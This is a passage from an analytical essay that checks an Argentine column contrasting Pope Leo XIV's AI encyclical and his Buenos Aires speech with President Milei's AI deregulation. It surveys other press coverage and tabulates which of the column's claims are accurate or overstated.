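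Martínez devotes much more of his short column to Leo than to the government. He names neither Milei nor Sturzenegger and does not mention the company bill. His link for the claim about total deregulation goes to Perfil's report on Leo's October address, so readers have to check the government's position elsewhere.

The remark about Silicon Valley is mostly a guess. A co-founder of Anthropic spoke at the launch of the encyclical, and a company that already tests its models thoroughly might welcome a law that made its competitors do the same. Companies that sell hiring software would have more reason to worry about such a law.

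### Lejtman's report and the June columns

Lejtman's report for Infobae, from ten days earlier, is a better guide to Milei's views because it quotes him at greater length. In the speech it quotes, to the US Chamber of Commerce, Milei first said that his side favors regulating nothing and only afterwards allowed for *ex post* rules. The second philosophy Martínez describes matches the first statement but omits that allowance.

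Lejtman also describes two competing political and legal approaches to AI in the West and places the United States among the opponents of preventive regulation. This makes Milei's position look less eccentric than it does in Martínez's column. By his account, the first pope from the United States disagrees with his own country's approach as well as Argentina's.

Some of Lejtman's contrast is cultural. He compares the people Leo cites in the encyclical, such as Nelson Mandela, Hannah Arendt, Plato and J.R.R. Tolkien, with the names in Milei's speeches, including Donald Trump, Adam Smith, Thomas Edison, Joseph Schumpeter, the Terminator, Astroboy and Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. These lists are weak evidence about policy, since someone could admire Tolkien and still oppose AI regulation.

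Lejtman expected Leo to set out his position on AI during the trip, but Leo did so only briefly in Argentina. Commentators who wanted to portray a direct confrontation had to rely on the encyclical and the October address. Some had been portraying one since June.

In *Defender y custodiar lo humano*, published in a Panamanian newspaper on 17 June, Casas Zamora (2026) contrasts Milei's Financial Times article with the encyclical. He treats the two texts as opposing visions of humanity's relationship with AI and sees the debate as more about democracy and the human condition than about technology. His column appeared less than two weeks after Milei's article and almost five months before the visit, so the contrast did not originate in Argentina or as a reaction to anything Leo said in Buenos Aires.

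Neilson (2026), in *El Papa contra la inteligencia artificial*, instead presents Leo as preaching against new technologies and sees a tension between tradition and modernity. This is less accurate than Martínez's version. Leo writes that the main choice is not between saying yes or no to technology, and most of what he asks for would be pointless in a country without AI. The economist Juan Carlos de Pablo (2026), in *La encíclica que es mucho más que la inteligencia artificial*, was more interested in what the letter reveals about Leo's concerns than in AI itself. His reading is a useful corrective because the dispute with Milei gives little sense of how much of *Magnifica Humanitas* is about work, property, war and the history of Church doctrine.

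### Articles that concentrated on Leo

Not every Argentine newspaper built its coverage around the contrast. On the day Leo arrived, La Nación's *Mundo laboral, inteligencia artificial y justicia social* (Stang, 2026) introduced readers to Leo's ideas about poverty and inequality and his call to act before new technology excludes people. El Día's *León XIV frente a la inteligencia artificial* (2026) covered similar topics the same day.

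El Día's article still brings out a disagreement that Martínez misses. In its account of the encyclical, Leo wants fairness at every stage of economic activity, from obtaining resources to production and consumption, and rejects creating wealth first and distributing it afterwards. Milei responds to worries about jobs by saying that investment and growth come first and employment follows. A government could accept or reject Milei's view whether it had a strict AI law or none.

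Camila Velasco, an industrial engineer who runs a consultancy and presents a program about AI, admits in Perfil that the visit can be read as a political contrast. She is more interested in the fact that a pope with a mathematics degree came to talk about what people cannot delegate to a machine. Leo earned the degree at Villanova University in 1977, and it supports calling him a technological pope better than Martínez's point that he speaks English does.

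Velasco's own argument is that a machine can answer quickly, and sometimes well, but cannot take responsibility for what follows. By discernment she means deciding what is advisable and answering for the consequences. She thinks the danger is gradual, because nothing goes wrong on the day a person stops exercising judgment. Her reading of the UCA speech is more practical than Martínez's, because a hospital or an accounting firm could act on it without waiting for Congress.

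### Support for Milei

*¿Quién controla la IA?* (Maestre, 2026), published in the Spanish outlet Libertad Digital in June, compares Leo and Milei. Maestre writes that men like Milei can only work to control the evils that come from the misuse of their freedom. This is close to the *ex post* doctrine and gives it a moral basis that Milei's economic arguments lack. If people are free, some will do harm, and the law should deal with that harm without abolishing the freedom. A Catholic could accept this as a general principle, since the Church also teaches that people are free and often misuse their freedom.

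The argument about misused freedom settles less about AI than it seems to, because much of what Leo worries about comes from systems that work as their owners intended, or from errors that nobody chose. When a faulty program rejects a job applicant, for example, the applicant has not misused any freedom, and the employer who bought the program may not have either.

An opinion piece in Diario Panorama had defended the company bill. Writers who agreed had little to gain from attacking Leo during the visit, when the government itself was being polite to him. The November columns may therefore give an unbalanced impression of what Argentines thought about AI rules.

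### Common ground

Leo and Milei agree on more than the columns suggest, although the agreement usually runs out quickly.

At UCA, Leo recognized the right to private property but added that it is "always burdened by a social mortgage", as quoted in Perfil. He said people are custodians of an inheritance, not its absolute owners. As with a mortgaged house, the owner can use or sell the property and keep strangers out, but someone else has a claim on it. By that reasoning, an AI company could own its model and profit from it but still owe something to the people whose writing trained it. Milei would accept the company's ownership but reject that obligation, at least if the state collected what was owed.

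El Día quotes Leo's statement, in his exhortation on love for the poor, that the most important way to help a poor person is to help them get a good job. Leo also cites Saint Augustine's thought that it would be better for nobody to go hungry than always to have somebody to give bread to. A minister who wanted to cut welfare could quote both passages, but Leo still considers assistance indispensable where people cannot find work, and by a good job he means one with fair pay and decent conditions.

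Leo shares Milei's distrust of the state but also distrusts large companies, as the passage on subsidiarity quoted by El Pregonero shows. Both would probably oppose a ministry that decided what a chatbot may say about politics. They disagree about a company that decides the same thing, because Milei would trust competitors to correct it.

The overlap on human responsibility could have the most practical effect. Leo wants an identifiable person behind every AI system, and Milei's bloc in the Senate has promised that somebody will answer for each automated company. The promise falls short of Leo's demand because the responsible party may be another company. But the two sides could close that gap by changing a few words in the bill, without agreeing on markets or social justice.

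### The Pope in domestic politics

Argentines call the split between supporters and opponents of the former presidents Néstor and Cristina Kirchner *la grieta* (the rift). GDA's *Ni aun de viaje León XIV se olvida de la IA* (2026), an opinion piece from La Nación, recalls that both sides found reasons to resent Francis, because he had a tense relationship with the Kirchner governments as archbishop but received Cristina Kirchner more than once as pope. The writer thinks it may have been for the best that Francis never visited Argentina as pope, because his blunt style might have provoked unwelcome reactions.

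Leo had no such history in Argentina. The writer describes him as measured and delicate, a good choice for a complicated time, and worries more about technology magnates more powerful than governments than about Milei's deregulation. But the piece opens with a joke mocking Milei's claim that 95 percent of journalists take bribes. It closes with a line from the encyclical about avoiding words that humiliate, and adds "this goes for everyone". Most readers will have thought first of Milei. The writer regrets that the last pope fell into *la grieta*, but has trouble keeping Leo out of it.

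Milei's insults also gave many journalists a grievance against him before they wrote about AI. This is a reason to check their contrast against the bills and speeches, though it does not make the contrast wrong.

In *Carta de un León a otro* ("Letter from one Lion to another"), La Rosa imagines the Pope handing Milei two encyclicals. The column appeared in the Mendoza newspaper Los Andes four days after Leo left Argentina, and its title plays on the Pope's name and Milei's nickname. Leo finished *Magnifica Humanitas* before Milei's article on AI companies appeared, and presenting the encyclical as a message to one president understates its scope, though the image works well in a column.

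### Checking the column's claims

Martínez gets the Pope's general position right and is less reliable on the government's.

| Claim in the column | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At UCA, Leo said that technology must always be subordinate to ethics and that algorithms cannot replace human judgment | The first half is exact, but the second is a paraphrase in quotation marks |
| Leo warned that automation without regulation destroys jobs | Too strong, since he said that it *can* put jobs at risk |
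| Leo spoke at the Vatican two weeks before the visit, to experts from the Future of Life Institute | He spoke nine days before it, at a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life organized |
| Leo opposes rights and legal personality for AI and wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Accurate |
| Leo proposes legal frameworks, independent oversight and a distribution of technological power | Accurate for the encyclical, but he did not ask for all this in Argentina |
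| The government is betting on total deregulation | Overstated, because Milei accepts some *ex post* rules and older laws still apply |
| No prior controls | Accurate as a promise about new AI rules, but some general laws already require checks in advance |
| Limited liability for companies | Already law for ordinary companies, and the bill would apply it to automated ones |
| Tax benefits for anyone who operates with AI agents | A promise that the company bill does not contain |

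The errors in the date and the institute's name are minor, but the altered quotation matters. La Nación had printed the sentence two days earlier with "discernment" where Martínez has "judgment", and with a second half about the worker's presence and effort that Martínez omits. The word change makes Leo easier to refute, because software already beats human judgment at some tasks, while discernment also includes taking responsibility for the decision. The omission also turns a sentence about labor into one about machines.

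Martínez's three claims about the government's policy closely match Milei's pitch to AI companies at the United Nations in September. But he writes in the present tense, as if all three were in force, and a reader could easily conclude that a company in Córdoba already gets a tax break for using AI agents.

Martínez describes the two philosophies less accurately than the facts around them, making the government sound more absolute than it is and the Pope milder. Milei's rhetoric comes close to treating every rule as an obstacle, but his government has accepted several, including one that entitles couriers to an explanation when an app suspends them. Leo wants more than to give progress a direction. He sometimes defends slower adoption, says that people must sometimes refuse an application of AI, and wants states to ban a class of weapons. A company whose product he would refuse would certainly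 see that as holding progress back.

Diario Junio was more careful in writing that the principles in the speech contrast with *much* of Milei's economic policy, which allows for the parts that don't conflict.

### What the two-sided framing leaves out

Argentina already has laws that cover AI, although the column gives the impression that it has none. The electrician whose loan the bank refused has some rights over her data, and a shop that sells her a defective AI product is liable for it. Legislators need to decide which gaps in those laws are worth closing, which is a narrower question than whether to regulate.

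The column also leaves out Congress, which Milei needs in order to pass a law. Deputies have already written the kind of rules that Martínez wants, but Brügge's and Pagano's bills differ on oversight and penalties, so supporters of regulation still have to settle those points. The bill on productive AI, which includes state-planned computing, fits neither of the two philosophies that Martínez contrasts. A senator who voted for compulsory insurance for automated companies and against any licence for AI models would also be hard to place in either camp.

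Martínez's most surprising omission is labor law: he reports Leo's warning about jobs but lists nothing the government has done about employment. The labor reform, which repealed most of the old rules on training, has been in force since March, while the company bill has not left the Senate. If Martínez wanted to show that deregulation already affects the people Leo addressed at UCA, the labor reform would have been a much better example than tax benefits that do not exist yet.

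Comparing a pope with a president also favors the pope. Leo can call for oversight without having to fund it, decide which official runs it or risk losing an election because a factory moved to Paraguay, while Milei has to put a figure on his tax benefits and find the votes for them. Leo's requests look simpler partly because nobody has yet had to turn them into an Argentine statute. It would be fairer to compare the company bill with Brügge's or Pagano's, clause by clause, looking at what each would cost and whom it would protect.

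Finally, Velasco's worry about people who stop thinking applies whichever side wins. The accountant who administers 300 automated companies might sign whatever her agents send her under a strict law or a loose one. A strict law could limit her to ten companies and make her keep records, but it would still be up to her to read them.
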